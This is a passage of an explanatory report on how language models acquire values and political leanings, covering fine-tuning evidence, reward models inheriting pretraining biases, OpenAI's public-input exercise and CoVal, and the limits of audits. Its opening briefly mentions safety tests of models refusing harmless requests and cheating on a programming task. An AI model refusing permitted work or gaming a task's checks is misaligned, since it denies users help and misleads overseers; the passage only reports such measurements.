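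There is similar evidence from much larger models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released ones on safety tests, such as how often they refused harmless requests or cheated on a programming task. These tests didn't cover political or moral opinions, and the researchers warn against assuming that other companies' models work the same way.

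### Values that a reward model starts with

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so the reward model has leanings before it is trained on raters' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

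In an earlier test by the same group, the researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The researchers then used 54 wordings, half asking for something good and half for something bad. When asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. When asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if these are real leanings. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

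The underlying language models had the same leanings. To show this, Christian and colleagues ran the RLHF equation backwards. In RLHF, a reward determines how the probabilities of a model's answers change. Given two existing models, one can therefore work out which reward would turn one into the other. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

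The first factor prevents words that neither model would use from dominating the results. In a comparison of small versions of the two models, "Freedom" scored highest of any word and "Love" scored almost the lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller versions, too.

The researchers trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to largely remove it. Even then, both models still differed from a third built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly from each other, though the training method may have preserved their original leanings.

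Those numbers are large compared with the datasets that researchers have balanced demographically. Sana and colleagues' panel of 145 people supplied 5,737 comparisons. The findings come from small models and mostly from one-word answers, so 100,000 isn't a general threshold. But they suggest that a small representative pool may not outweigh what the model learned from the text it was first trained on.

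Christian and colleagues' results can be reconciled with those of Buyl and colleagues, whose reward models copied raters' priorities fairly well. A reward model can match raters' choices on the kinds of comparison they made and keep its original leanings where those choices provided no guidance.

### OpenAI's public-input exercise

Members of the public can also judge a company's written rules, which affect a model in a different way. Of the roughly 1,000 people who ranked answers for OpenAI in 2025, about a third lived in the US and others in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and elsewhere. The participants were originally from more than 50 countries. All had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

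Each person judged answers to between five and 20 prompts. The company had prepared three of the four answers to each prompt to cover different realistic opinions, so participants chose from a wider range of opinions than raters usually do.

People agreed about 80 percent of the time with the rankings that GPT-5 Thinking derived from OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. They agreed especially often on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The figure partly depends on how GPT-5 Thinking read the rules, which are often vague. OpenAI also points out that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. And an average can hide a dissatisfied minority. The overall figure would still be about 80 percent if 5 percent of participants had agreed only 40 percent of the time and the rest had agreed 82 percent of the time.

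LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals at scale. It postponed another popular change, allowing erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and product work. OpenAI had said from the start that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules.

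*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), published participants' own reasons in the form of criteria they had written and rated for 986 prompts. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including conflicting ones. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

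One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for relevant Islamic context, and others ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version included neither. It called for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's average ranking about 75 percent of the time, so the average was easier to predict than individual preferences, as with demographic groups.

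### Why an audit can't identify the raters' part

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot answers surveys much as young graduates do, and its raters were mostly young graduates. This match doesn't by itself show that the raters passed on their opinions, though González Barman and colleagues write that politically unbalanced judgments in models seem to be associated with the demographic makeup of the people who evaluated them.

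But young graduates may also have written much of the text the model first learned from. The sample answers may have come from an earlier model with the same leanings. The developer's instructions may have told raters what to prefer, and an AI model may have judged the most sensitive answers. Companies often change several of these at once when they release a new model. Most also don't disclose who their raters were, so outsiders usually can't establish whether the raters resembled the group in question.

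Written rules can also hide raters' opinions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook, as a shared framework for training and evaluation. ChatGPT may therefore give a neutral answer about immigration because OpenAI requires it, whatever its raters think. Written rules are probably also why the model trained on the public's rules in Huang and colleagues' experiment became less similar to every political group.

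A model's answers can also change with the language of the question, even when its raters stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models leaned less toward secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the format of a question also matters, and Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable models' opinions are.

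Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret. If reversing the order of four options moved 10 percent of a model's answers by two steps, the similarity score for that question could change by up to 0.07, or 7 points. A change of that size in the same direction across a survey would be larger than the 2 to 3 points that separated Huang and colleagues' two models.

A developer could narrow down the causes, as Bhatia and colleagues did with small models, by putting the same questions to the base model, the version trained on sample answers, and the version trained on raters' choices before any AI feedback. A large change at the last step would be evidence that the preference data mattered, but the developer would still have to train again with different raters to learn whether the raters' backgrounds mattered. Outsiders can rarely compare these versions because most companies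 release only the finished model.
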